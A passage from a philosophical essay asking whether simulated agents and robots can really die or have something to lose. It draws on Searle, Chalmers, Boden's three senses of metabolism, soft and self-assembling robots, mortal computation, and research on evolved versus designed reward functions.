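Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks it probably goes wrong in relying on predictive processing, the theory that a brain works by predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. Seth's point about metabolism doesn't depend on that theory.

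These are reasonable objections to the claim that only living things can be conscious, but they don't show that a simulated metabolism is a real one. If the forager learned as well as a mouse, Schwitzgebel could fairly ask why the mouse should have experiences and the forager none, but the forager would still have no real metabolism. Dying also doesn't require consciousness. An oak tree can die, though most people doubt that it feels anything. Seth's theory is therefore more relevant to whether dying could be bad for the forager than to whether the forager dies.

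### Artificial coal and virtual calculators

Perdijk insists that a simulated agent really stops, and also argues that Searle chose a misleading example. Meteorologists model a rainstorm to predict the weather, so they have no reason to make the model wet, but people who try to build an artificial mind want an actual mind. Perdijk borrows a comparison from the philosopher Jack Copeland, who likened this to making artificial coal, which is real coal produced in a laboratory rather than a computer model of coal.

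The distinction is useful, but the maker's aims don't determine which side of it something falls on. Laboratory coal is coal because of what it is made of and how it burns. A weather model is dry even if the meteorologist wants it to be wet. So Perdijk has to show that the forager, or MAI, has the features that make something a case of survival.

He does give a reason to treat minds differently from rain. People exchange thoughts over the internet every day by sending only symbols between their computers, but simulated rain can't leak out of a machine. This supports the idea that a simulated mind could really think and communicate. It is less relevant to death, because a death can be real without being communicated.

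Perdijk's reply to another of Searle's arguments is more helpful. Searle imagined a man locked in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer following such rules would not understand Chinese. Perdijk imagines locking himself in a similar room and running MAI by hand. Incoming messages require him to keep altering his manuals, including a main manual that records MAI's homeostasis. Eventually he reaches an instruction to stop everything and wait for the door to open. When he comes out, he learns that the program failed to maintain its homeostasis and died.

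Perdijk never understood the symbols and is still well. He thinks neither fact matters, because he was only doing the computer's job. Likewise, a person understands things even though the atoms in their brain don't.

When a person dies, their atoms stay the same but are no longer organised in the same way. So the fact that MAI's death leaves the computer unchanged doesn't make that death unreal, though it could be unreal for some other reason.

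But when Perdijk leaves the room, the main manual is still there, with all his changes. Someone could alter the fatal entry, send him back in and have him continue from the next line. An animal's organisation begins to break down soon after death, and nobody can restart it where it left off.

In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) argues more generally that virtual objects are real digital objects rather than fictions. In Futures Podcast's *Virtual Reality is Genuine Reality w/ David Chalmers*, he describes them as made of bits and computational processes. On his view, the forager's energy is a real state of a computer's memory that affects what the program does next, and the forager's death is a real event in the computer.

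Even if the forager's last digital event is real, it does not follow that it is a death. Claus Beisbart argues in *Virtual Realism* (2019) that if Chalmers is right about virtual reality, his view should also apply to scientific simulations. A weather model would then contain a real digital storm, but no rain would fall on London. Someone who calls the forager's death fake can accept everything Chalmers says about digital objects and deny only that this event is a death.

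Another of Chalmers's ideas, organisational invariance, is more useful here. Juul (2019) explains in *Virtual Reality* that Chalmers considers a virtual calculator a real calculator because calculating depends only on how a thing's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point. A simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculator really adds, and people can play real Atari games on a simulated Atari console.

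Juul objects that virtual things always copy their originals selectively. The forager's designer copied how an animal loses energy and permanently stops, but left out its cells and chemistry. These omissions needn't matter if survival is organisationally invariant, meaning that it depends only on how a system's parts interact, but they matter a great deal if survival is like wetness, which simulated water lacks.

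### Stopping and starving

When an animal starves to death, its body runs out of something it needs, and it permanently stops functioning. When the forager's energy reaches zero, a process running on a physical machine really does stop, but not because it ran out of anything it needed. The machine had plenty of power.

Perdijk relies on the fact that the process stops, and for some kinds of survival this may be enough. A chess club can survive for a century while all its members change, and it can close without any of them dying. A language dies when nobody speaks it, though like the club it has no metabolism. If survival just means that some form of organisation continues, then simulated survival is real survival, just as simulated calculation is real calculation.

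*The Morphospace of Consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues, 2017) takes a similar approach to wakefulness. Doctors can measure wakefulness in people by how much glucose the brain uses, and the paper suggests that in machines it might correspond to the ability to function autonomously. The paper also lists the simulated consciousness of virtual agents as a separate type, alongside biological consciousness. This shows how someone might define the relevant properties without mentioning chemistry, but it is not evidence that any virtual agent has them.

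Natural selection also seems to carry over into a simulation. The agents in Gonçalves's model copy themselves, and those that run out of energy make no more copies, so programs that avoid running out really do become more common in the computer's memory. Anyone who thinks that purposes come from selection has a reason to take death in such a simulation seriously, even if no agent in it is alive. This reason doesn't apply to the forager, which makes no copies of itself.

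A thought experiment also supports the view that simulated death is real. If all of us had always lived in a perfect computer simulation, people would still have died, and a widow who learned the truth would still have reason to grieve. But the example depends on the simulated people having minds and lives to lose, and Seth would doubt that a conventional computer could produce such people. Someone who disagrees with him would still have to explain what the forager has that resembles a human life.

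Stopping is also too common in computers to count as death by itself. An egg-timer program counts down to zero and closes, and nobody thinks it has died. The forager differs because it acts to avoid stopping. However, a chess program also acts to avoid checkmate, and when it fails, it has really lost the game. It would still be odd to feel sorry for the program, so a consequence can be real under the rules of a game without being bad for the player.

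A mouse without food dies because its cells need fuel to keep working, whereas the forager stops at zero energy only because its designer added a rule that shuts it down. Perdijk is right that the forager's end is real, but it doesn't starve, as his critic points out. This is a problem for the claim that the forager's hunger signal is for getting energy because energy keeps the forager going. Energy keeps it going only in the sense that the designer shuts it down without it.

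### Three ways for the forager to end

Suppose the forager has made its two trips to the meal and learned to value walking there at 31 and eating at 40. It then takes a wrong turn, and its energy reaches zero.

When the forager dies, the program may reset it. Energy goes back to 100 and temperature to 50, and the forager returns to its starting place with everything it has learned. Researchers often train reinforcement-learning agents this way, in a long series of short runs. The forager loses little besides its place in the world. It can even learn from having died, which an animal cannot, so this kind of death is more like an accident that an animal survives and learns from.

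Depending on how the designer calculates the reward, dying could even become attractive. Suppose the forager's temperature is right and its energy is 5. A walk that uses 5 units raises its drive from 95 to 100, for a reward of −5. If the program treats the reset as the next event in the forager's life, drive then falls from 100 to 0, for a reward of 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fatal walk is worth

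$$-5+0.9\times100=85.$$

Two meals in a row would be worth only $40+0.9\times40=76$, so the forager would learn to starve itself. The designer can prevent this by not counting the reset as an event, but then the forager avoids dying because of how she calculates its rewards. Calling an event "death" doesn't make it bad by the agent's own standard.

Suppose instead that there is no automatic reset, but the designer saved a copy of the forager after its first trip, when it valued walking at −5. She now loads this copy, which lacks the lesson of the second trip, that walking is worthwhile because it leads to food. If the restored forager is the same individual, it has suffered something like memory loss after a concussion. If it is a new individual, the old forager is gone and a less experienced copy has replaced it.

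The second description looks better if the designer starts the copy an hour before the original runs out of energy. There would then be two foragers, and feeding one would not feed the other. When the original ran out, nobody would say it had survived because its copy was eating well. The copy would be exactly the same if she started it an hour afterwards, so it is hard to see how the delay could mean that the original survived.

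Whichever description is right, the restored forager cannot detect what it lost, because its drive measures only energy and temperature. The designer notices the loss because she has to repeat the training.

In the third case, the designer deletes the forager, everything it learned and all the backups. Christov-Moore and colleagues require something close to this, that death allow no reset from outside. But even deletion may not be final. If the designer still has the original code and a record of the random numbers the program used, she can rerun the simulation and get the same forager, which will learn the same things and take the same wrong turn. To make the deletion permanent, she must also destroy this record, whereas a dead mouse leaves nothing from which anyone could repeat its life.

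These cases are hard to judge partly because the designer decides what counts as the forager. *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?* (Froese and Di Paolo, 2008) discusses a similar problem in simulated evolution, where the experimenter decides in advance what counts as an individual agent. If the forager is a single run, from its start to zero energy, it ends in all three cases. If the forager is what it has learned, it survives the reset, partly survives the restoration and ends when the designer deletes it. Nobody has to decide this for a mouse, because the mouse's own activity holds one body together and keeps it distinct from its surroundings.

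The forager's programmed values don't treat deletion as a loss either. Suppose the designer deletes it when energy and temperature are both at their set points. Its drive is zero, so it has no need left to reduce. If it had carried on, it might have used 5 units of energy and then eaten enough to replace them, for a total of

$$-5+0.9\times5=-0.5.$$

Deletion is worth zero, so by this standard a contented forager is slightly better off deleted. No possible future would be better for it than deletion, because an agent that starts with no drive can never earn a positive total reward. A hungry forager could lose by being deleted, since it would miss the reward for returning to its set point. The designer could make every death a loss by adding a bonus for each moment the forager exists. But she would then be building in the value of survival directly, which the set points for energy and temperature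 did not provide.

When the designer permanently deletes the forager, something is certainly gone, and if she spent a week training it, she loses that work. But it is hard to say that the forager has lost anything when neither its own programmed standard nor a living body makes its end bad for it.

### Removing the danger with one edit

Now suppose that just before the forager runs out of energy, the designer deletes the line of code that makes it stop at zero. Its energy falls to 0 and then to −5, and the forager keeps walking.

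A programmer's ability to save a simulated agent doesn't by itself make the danger fake. A state governor can sometimes save a condemned prisoner by signing a piece of paper, and a doctor can save many people with blood poisoning by giving them antibiotics. If the governor or the doctor does nothing, the deaths are real. That is true even though the governor's colleagues wrote the law under which the prisoner would die.

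A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic treats the infection, whereas a designer who deletes the stopping rule removes the forager's need for energy without supplying any. The forager can then sense, learn and move as well at an energy level of −200 as it did at 60. Its behavior up to the point where the rule would have stopped it would also have been the same if she had never written the rule, because the drive formula has no term for death. Nobody could delete a mouse's need for food and leave the rest of the mouse unchanged.

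A designer could make the need harder to remove. Froese and Di Paolo mention a 1974 model of self-production by Varela, Maturana and Uribe. The model is a cellular automaton, a grid whose squares change according to fixed rules. In models of this kind, parts of a simulated cell's boundary can decay while other simulated processes replace them. No separate rule has to stop a cell that fails to make repairs, because its boundary falls apart.

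The programmer could save such a cell by setting the rate of decay to zero. But that would change the simulated chemistry that the whole cell depends on, whereas she could save the forager by deleting a rule whose only effect is to kill it. If some being could make people immortal by changing the laws of physics, human deaths would still be real. The programmer's power to edit the simulation is therefore a weak reason to deny that the cell's death is real. It is a better reason to deny that the forager's death is real, because the edit shows that the forager's energy did nothing to keep it running.

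Froese and Di Paolo discuss an objection from Alvaro Moreno and his colleagues in San Sebastián, who argue that the building blocks of a simulated cell are inert. Molecules react because of their own properties, whereas the parts of a simulation do only what a program makes them do. Froese and Di Paolo accept this as a reason not to expect real living systems from evolutionary robotics.

Another part of the objection holds however detailed the simulation becomes. The simulated boundary decays only because a programmer wrote a rule for decay, whereas a real cell's membrane decays without anyone having written one. Without that rule, the simulated boundary would stay as it was for as long as the computer kept it in memory.

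## Whether a physical body makes the consequences real

Perdijk's first reply to people who call MAI's consequences fake is that "nothing about its demise will be fake" if MAI controls a robot and neglects what that body needs. The robot would have to gather and store real energy, and MAI would stop when the store was empty. No one has to program a battery to run down, and the body could also break.

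The reply works well against the example of the simulated forager that was saved by an edit. When the designer deleted the line of code that stopped it at zero energy, the forager kept walking with negative energy. Many real devices have a similar line. A laptop usually shuts itself down shortly before its battery is empty to protect the user's files. If someone deletes that line, the laptop runs for a few more minutes and then stops anyway.

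A body also gives the agent more to learn about. Perdijk wants MAI to have sensors for both the outside world and its own condition, and to connect what they register. A robot that can use organic matter as fuel might learn that a dead mouse means energy, while a live mouse gnawing its cables means danger. He suggests adding sensors for heat, cold, impact and radiation, so that more events could turn out well or badly for the robot. The harm a real mouse does depends on the mouse and the cable, whereas in a simulation the designer would have to decide how much harm it does.

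### Building a robot that can be damaged

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio make a more detailed proposal for giving robots something to lose. They object that researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals these are. A chess program, for example, plays to win because its programmers wanted it to. Man and Damasio think that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself.

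Engineers usually try to make robots tougher, but Man and Damasio start "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability", as quoted by the popular-culture site Nerdist. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they reason that a robot has no use for feelings as long as people keep its wires connected and its temperature comfortable, because feelings are useful to something that could be harmed and can do something about it.

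Soft materials suit this purpose because they are easy to damage and can register the damage. One existing electronic skin is a rubbery material containing droplets of liquid metal. A tear ruptures the droplets and changes how well electricity flows across the damaged surface. A computer can measure this change, whereas a scratched steel panel produces no signal.

The robot must then connect the damage with its cause. Man and Damasio propose using deep learning for this, because many-layered neural networks can combine different kinds of input. For example, a network can learn which lip movements go with which speech sounds. They expect that it could also learn how events outside the robot affect its internal condition. Suppose a robot with this skin tears it while pushing through a bramble bush, and its camera records thorns just before the electrical change. After a few such accidents,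 the sight of thorns would be enough to predict a tear, and the robot could go round the bush.

Man and Damasio hope that such robots would solve problems their designers had not foreseen. "Basic goals and values would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed," they write. That is plausible for a goal such as avoiding brambles, but less so for the value that makes a tear bad. The network learns that thorns predict a change in electrical flow. It could learn this equally well if the designer had programmed the robot to seek such changes, and the robot would then push into brambles instead of avoiding them.

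Man and Damasio are more cautious about feeling than their title suggests. They think present robots have no feelings, because nobody has designed them to represent their internal states in a way that would let them experience those states. Machines with something like homeostasis might acquire a source of motivation akin to feelings. But they accept that these machines might only act "as if they have feeling" and never have "full-blown inner experience in the human sense". They would still expect the machines to be more intelligent and better behaved. A robot that carefully protected its skin would therefore support their claims about behaviour, but it would not show that the robot felt pain when its skin tore.

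Man and Damasio later worked with Hartmut Neven of Google on a much simpler system, which has no body. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) criticises earlier homeostatic machines, including Di Paolo's light-seeking robot, because their designers told them to keep certain arbitrary values within range. According to the paper, what these machines did never had consequences for their own workings.

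Their alternative is a neural network that identifies handwritten digits. The essential variable is its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each picture. Digits from 5 to 9 raise the rate and digits from 0 to 4 lower it. At regular intervals, the network can accept or refuse the current digit's effect. It first compares its accuracy on recent pictures at the old and new rates, and accepts the change if the new rate makes it more accurate.

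The learning rate is a better essential variable than the forager's energy because changing it changes how well the network works. If the rate falls close to zero, the network can hardly learn, without a separate rule to make that happen. So a program can depend on one of its own variables even without a body. But the rule that an 8 raises the learning rate is as arbitrary as the rule that a meal adds 40 units of energy. Also, in the pseudocode that Man and colleagues print, the change depends on how the network classifies the digit, whereas a poisonous mushroom harms a person who eats it even if they think it is edible. If the network misclassifies a 3 as an 8 and accepts the effect, its learning rate rises as it would for a real 8.

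### Boden's three kinds of metabolism

A steel robot, a soft robot and a mouse all have physical bodies, but they use energy differently. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asked whether artificial life could really be alive. She distinguished three senses of "metabolism", each more demanding than the last, which help to compare the robots and the mouse.

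In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist. The simulated forager meets this condition, as does every other running program, because cutting power to the computer stops it.

The second sense of metabolism requires an individual supply of energy that the thing uses for its own behaviour. When the supply is gone and the thing can't get more, it dies. Boden says that many simulated animals only model this kind of metabolism, because their energy levels, which rise when they eat and fall when they fight or mate, are numbers and not real stores of energy. This is true even of detailed simulations. The norns, animals in the 1990s computer game Creatures, had 255 simulated chemicals, with a rough version of glucose metabolism and an immune system, but no actual glucose. Some players mourned when a norn died.

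In the third sense, which Boden thinks is what biologists normally mean, an organism also uses energy to build and maintain its body. A toy car uses its battery to move, while a mouse uses much of its food to replace cells and repair tissue. According to Boden, this leads to budgeting because an organism that took in energy only at the moment of need would be helpless in a shortage. Storing even a small surplus would therefore be a great advantage. The organism then needs further chemistry to convert the surplus into a form it can store, release the energy later and get rid of the waste.

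Boden concludes that current robots do not, strictly speaking, have bodies, because she defines a body as the physical side of a living system, which the system creates and maintains through its own metabolism. She allows that people might one day make an artefact with an unfamiliar chemistry that metabolised in this sense, and she would call it alive. She also has doubts about including evolution in the definition of life. If genetic engineers made an organism that was incapable of variation, it could not evolve, so such a definition would exclude it even if it fed and repaired itself.

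A defender of Perdijk might accept all this and say that a robot can have something to lose without being alive. Boden's argument doesn't rule that out, since it is about what life is. But her distinctions show how much of a robot's activity goes into keeping it in existence.

### Robots that recharge, heal and take parts

Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. They ran on batteries and periodically stopped what they were doing to recharge. Boden says that robots like these would count as alive in the second sense of metabolism. They used real energy and could run out of it. But people had to supply the electricity, and the tortoises used none of it to repair themselves. The same is true of a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock to recharge.

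A robot that fed on organic matter would need people less, because it could find fuel where nobody had installed a charger. Examples would be Perdijk's robot that uses dead mice and the robot with a microbial fuel cell that Sims describes. If the energy only drove their wheels, they would still metabolise only in the second sense. Sims's robot would be a machine with living parts. Boden discusses the opposite, a person with a pacemaker. The pacemaker doesn't metabolise, so by her standard it is not part of the person's body, even if the person would die without it.

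Self-healing materials come closer to bodily maintenance. Bram Vanderborght, of VUB in Brussels, leads a project to make soft robots from them. According to The Robot Report, healing in trials took from a few seconds to a week, depending on where the damage was and how bad it was. Lab Manager's *Self-Healing Robots That ‘Feel Pain’* describes plans to add damage detection and self-healing sensors, using machine learning to help integrate them. This would supply the useful response to a tear that Man and Damasio's robot needs. But closing a cut only rejoins material the robot already has, which people have to make, whereas a mouse makes new skin from its food.

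Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that grow by taking in new parts (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025). The robots are made of Truss Links, 28-centimetre bars that can extend to 43 centimetres and have magnets at both ends. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. They set two conditions for robot metabolism. A robot must grow using its own abilities, with help only from robots made of the same components, and it may receive only energy and robot parts from outside.

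In the main demonstration, three links joined to form a triangle and three others formed a star. The triangle connected to the star, and the combined shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a 10-degree slope. In another experiment, a robot with a walking stick reached down through a slot and lifted the parts of a second robot so they could form a tetrahedron too.

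Some robots also recovered from damage. Wyder and colleagues let several shapes crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge, and some that broke apart on landing reassembled, though other attempts failed when the links rolled away. Links are programmed to contract and let go when their batteries run too low, which Wyder and colleagues compare to programmed cell death. One robot replaced a "dead" link that it had been using as a walking stick. It attached itself to a fresh link, dropped the old one, toppled over twice to get into position, and picked up the new one.

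People did much of the work in the physical experiments. A human operator controlled the links from a keyboard in all of them, sometimes by starting a short pre-written routine. Over 37 attempts to fold the tetrahedron, the researchers kept adjusting the surroundings, for example by moving the obstacle it leaned on and flattening the carpet. The first success took six more attempts after the last adjustment.

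Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the links received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat shape that precedes the tetrahedron appeared in 44.3% of them, partly because the links started close together, but no tetrahedron formed. They infer that one would have formed eventually, so links could "grow" without a controller. This is presumably possible, since random commands might happen to match a skilled operator's, but the experiments don't show how likely it is.

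Taking in ready-made parts is not enough reason to dismiss these robots, because animals do it too. Humans cannot make nine of the amino acids they need and have to get them from food, and Wyder and colleagues compare their robots' links to amino acids. But a mouse uses amino acids to build proteins, including the proteins that do the building, while no robot in these experiments made a link or any part of one. The robots can replace parts, which the tortoises could not, but they do not produce themselves in Boden's third sense. They also ran on the charge in their batteries and could not recharge as the tortoises did, though Wyder and colleagues mention a charging circuit as a possible improvement.

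The dead walking stick also complicates Perdijk's reply. Its battery ran down on its own, but its program made it detach from the robot. The links hold together with permanent magnets, which need no power, so without that instruction the link would apparently have stayed attached after its battery died. Even in a physical robot, then, a dramatic consequence of running out of energy may be programmed.

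### Learning that dies with the hardware

If someone crushes a robot but has a copy of its memory, they can load the copy into another robot of the same design. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton coined the term "mortal computation" for machines that would make this impossible. Ororbia and Friston (2023) develop the idea in *Mortal Computation*. They call ordinary software immortal because it is separate from any particular hardware, so people can copy it to a new machine when the old one fails. In mortal computation, the calculations are inseparable from the physical material that carries them out. When the hardware fails, the machine's knowledge and quirks are lost too.

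Ororbia and Friston admit that giving up copies might seem foolhardy, but they expect it to save energy. One of the physical principles they discuss sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information:

$$E_{\min}=k_BT\ln 2.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, the minimum is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. This limit applies to all computers, so it doesn't by itself favour mortal ones. In practice, mortal hardware would save energy by doing the arithmetic in the memory itself. A conventional computer has to move data between a processor and a separate memory chip, which takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing the arithmetic.

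This alone would not make the learning mortal, because if all chips were identical, someone could copy the settings from one to another. But suppose a connection on one chip lets through 3% more current than the same connection on the next, and thousands of other connections also differ slightly. A network that learned on the first chip would have adjusted to these differences, so its settings might work badly on the second chip, which would have to be trained separately.

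Some of the doubts about simulated death wouldn't apply to a forager that ran on such hardware. Its designer couldn't restore it from a backup or repeat its life from a record of random numbers. Crushing the chip would permanently erase everything the forager had learned.

Ororbia and Friston connect this with the philosophical idea that life has purpose partly because it ends. They think that animals' knowledge of their finite existence, even if only implicit, motivates them to reproduce and maintain themselves. However, being impossible to copy does not give a thing that motive. If the only manuscript of a novel burns, the loss matters to the novel's author and readers, not to the manuscript. The loss of a mortal chip might likewise not matter to the chip. With the right kind of memory, the chip could also spend years on a shelf without power and lose nothing it had learned.

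Ororbia and Friston also draw on accounts of living systems that assemble and maintain themselves. A mortal computer that did this would come much closer to Boden's third sense of metabolism. But that would be because it maintained itself, which a machine with easily copied software could also do.

### When the battery is flat

Suppose Perdijk's robot runs out of energy in a corridor one night. A cleaner plugs it in the next morning, and it resumes with everything it had learned still in memory. The danger Perdijk describes was real, and the robot failed to avoid it, but the only consequence was that it spent the night switched off.

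Boden says that a frozen spore may stop metabolising altogether, but people don't call it dead if it could start again in suitable conditions. Maturana and Varela are stricter, and hold that a living thing has died if its self-production stops. If Boden is right, the robot resembles a dormant spore more than a dead mouse. The robot's need for a cleaner doesn't change this, because a solar-powered robot that ran flat overnight could start again by itself after sunrise.

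Perdijk can answer that a robot's body is also prone to destruction. If the robot runs out of energy on a beach at low tide, it will soon be under salt water, and recharging will not revive it. This is a better example of death than an empty battery. But the sea destroys the robot, and the lack of energy only prevents it from getting away. A starving mouse dies even if nothing outside harms it, because it is precarious and its cells break down without fuel.

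A designer could narrow this difference by building a boat-shaped robot with a slow leak and an electric pump that keeps the water away from its circuits. If the battery ran flat, the robot would flood and be ruined, even though nothing in its program tells it to stop. The danger is partly the designer's invention, since she could have sealed the hull, but she did not choose that salt water destroys circuits, and she can't save the flooded robot by editing its program. The robot's activity would help preserve its body, though the pump wouldn't make or repair its other parts.

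The designer would still choose the set points, but unlike the designer of the simulated MAI, she can get them wrong, because the battery is real. Suppose the charger is half an hour away and the motors use 20 watts, so the journey takes 10 watt-hours. The robot will reach the charger if she programs it to turn back with 15 watt-hours left, but it will stop halfway if she programs it to turn back with 5.

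But a threshold of 5 watt-hours is wrong only if the robot is supposed to get back. If she wants it to drive as far as possible into a cave, send pictures and stay there, turning back at 5 watt-hours would waste energy, and the best threshold would be zero. The same battery and motors could serve either mission. Man and Damasio's soft skin doesn't determine what a robot is for either. A robot that seeks out brambles will soon ruin its skin, but that is a failure only if the robot was meant to last, and its designer may have built it to clear brambles.

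## Whether programmed drives do the work of evolved ones

Once people agree that a robot is meant to last, they can judge its threshold for turning back, and every other drive its designer gives it, by whether it helps the robot last. They can judge evolved drives in animals the same way. Experimenters can measure whether programmed drives do this as well as evolved ones, regardless of whose purposes the drives serve. Most, however, have studied only one kind of drive, and very few have compared the two directly.

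### Letting evolution choose the goals

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether simulated organisms could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Selection works through births and deaths, so it gives an organism no guidance from one action to the next. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a way around this that gives each organism two neural networks. Evolution sets the organism's goals through an inherited evaluation network, which stays fixed for life and scores how well things are going. The organism learns to reach those goals by adjusting a separate action network to get better scores.

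Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. This is evidence that inherited goals and lifetime learning help each other. But that comparison doesn't show how organisms would have done with goals written by a designer.

Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist in Japan, used real robots called Cyber Rodents to study learning and evolution in agents that had to preserve and reproduce themselves. The robots could capture battery packs and exchange "genes", meaning pieces of their control programs, by infrared. MIT Technology Review's *i rodent* describes the 22-centimetre robots foraging for fresh batteries on the floor while one of them sat still. Doya called that one lazy because it didn't spend energy to get a reward.

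Usually a researcher's computer scores evolving robots and decides which ones to copy. *Biologically inspired embodied evolution of survival* proposes leaving evaluation, selection and reproduction to the robots. In a later study, *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014), robots could either capture energy sources or look for mates. Robots with more energy reproduced more successfully, but feeding took time away from attracting a partner. Two types of robot emerged. When they could see both an energy source and a possible mate, foragers always went for the energy source, while trackers kept following the mate if their energy was above a threshold.

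A designer who chose one threshold for every robot would have missed this mixture. But the experiment doesn't show that her robots would have done worse, because it didn't test any colony with a threshold chosen by a designer.

### Why it can pay to reward drinking when only eating counts

A designer who wants an agent to eat will naturally reward it for eating. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that this can be a poor choice even when eating is all that counts. They distinguish an agent's fitness, which is a score for its whole life, from its reward, which it learns from at every step. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

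$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\left[F(h_r)\right].$$

Here $h_r$ is the history of everything that happens to an agent that learns from reward $r$ in a randomly chosen environment, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. The history depends on how the agent learns as well as on its environment, so the best reward for one learner may not be the best for another.

Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner, water in another and barriers between some squares. Each meal stopped its hunger for one step and earned one point of fitness. Water earned no fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. After a drink, its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent used Q-learning, and the researchers tried 3,240 different rewards. Each reward gave a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty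 or not.

An agent rewarded only for eating did very badly. To earn that reward even once, it had to find the water, drink, cross to the food and eat before it got thirsty again. Neighbouring corners are five squares apart, so even an agent that walked straight from the water to food in the next corner, without a failed move, would still be able to eat on arrival only about 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

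The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The difference of 0.04 penalizes thirst, so drinking raises the agent's reward immediately, before the agent has learned that drinking leads to food. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. With some other reward functions, agents were thirsty much less often but spent so much effort avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

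In theory, Q-learning eventually finds the best behaviour, so a thirst penalty helps an agent with one short life in which to learn more than it would help an agent with unlimited time. Some of the benefit may also come from increased exploration. The agent's estimates of how good each action is start close to zero, so if most of what it tries earns a small penalty, untried actions look better and it explores more. Singh and colleagues suspect that a reward that is never negative does badly because it lacks this effect.

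In a second experiment, the food was inside boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 rewards penalised hunger slightly less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward practised opening boxes during the first half of their lives, although it gained them no food, and fed well as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only according to fitness had to learn about boxes after the food arrived.

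These results explain why animals might enjoy things that don't directly help them reproduce, such as play. They also make the designer's job look harder, because writing down the goal isn't enough. But a computer found these rewards by trying every one on a list, without mutation or inheritance. The researchers wrote the list and chose the measure of fitness. Their fitness-based rewards were also the best of a restricted class, not a designer's considered attempt. A designer who knew the grid's rules would probably have thought of penalising thirst, but might not have chosen the value 0.04.

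Researchers have since found quicker ways to search. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used artificial evolution to look for rewards and reported that agents learned better with them than with the task's natural reward. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that near-exhaustive search takes a lot of time, and describes later methods that evolve rewards as readable formulas. In *R^2E* (2026), a prompted AI model combines parts of the two best reward functions found so far, adds small changes and writes the result as program code. The parts reward behaviours such as approaching a goal or moving smoothly, so the search selects for performance on an engineer's task rather than for survival.

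*Mimicking Evolution* tries to do without evolved rewards. It calls a reward aligned with evolution if an agent that maximises the reward also maximises its fitness. Evolution aligns rewards slowly, over generations, and simulating both evolution and learning takes a lot of computing power. If a designer can write an aligned reward from the start, the agent can learn to maximise its fitness without simulated evolution. Supporters of programmed drives hope for something close to this, but the thirsty agent shows a limit. A reward only for eating was perfectly aligned with fitness as the researchers measured it, yet an agent with a finite life still learned badly from it.

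### Prey that inherit their fears

In a simulation by Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, nobody searched for good rewards. Simulated animals inherited their rewards, and those that ran out of energy died. The prey were circles that ate food scattered around a walled square, and the predators were larger circles that ate prey. Both used up energy by existing and by moving. They reproduced when they had enough of it, and their offspring inherited slightly altered versions of four numbers, the weights in this reward:

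$$r=w_{\text{eat}}\,n+0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,a+0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}}+0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}.$$

Here $n$ is the amount eaten at that step, $a$ is the effort of moving, and the two values of $s$ measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for none in view to 1 for contact. Suppose a prey animal inherits a $w_{\text{pred}}$ of −20. Touching a predator then reduces its reward by 2 units per step, which amounts to an inborn fear. If the weight is positive, it is rewarded for being near predators. Each offspring began with a random neural network, so it inherited no behaviour and had to learn how to move.

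Fear of predators is a good test because an animal that gets eaten can't learn from it. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times for 10.24 million steps each, which gave the prey between 473 and 501 generations. In every run both species evolved to like eating. Fear became common in several runs, but in two, most prey evolved to find predators attractive. These prey also evolved a strong liking for one another, and the researchers suggest that living in groups had made individual fear less necessary.

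The two strategies could also coexist. In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One formed larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. The fearful lineage became more numerous between 8 and 9 million steps. When the researchers gave predators bigger mouths, which made hunting easier, the prey evolved both more fear and more attraction to one another.

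Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, which was serious because they expected agents to live on 10 to 20 units. The agents didn't evolve a fear of pitfalls. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting is important for the evolution of fear. Unlike the predators, though, the pitfalls stayed still and didn't kill outright, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

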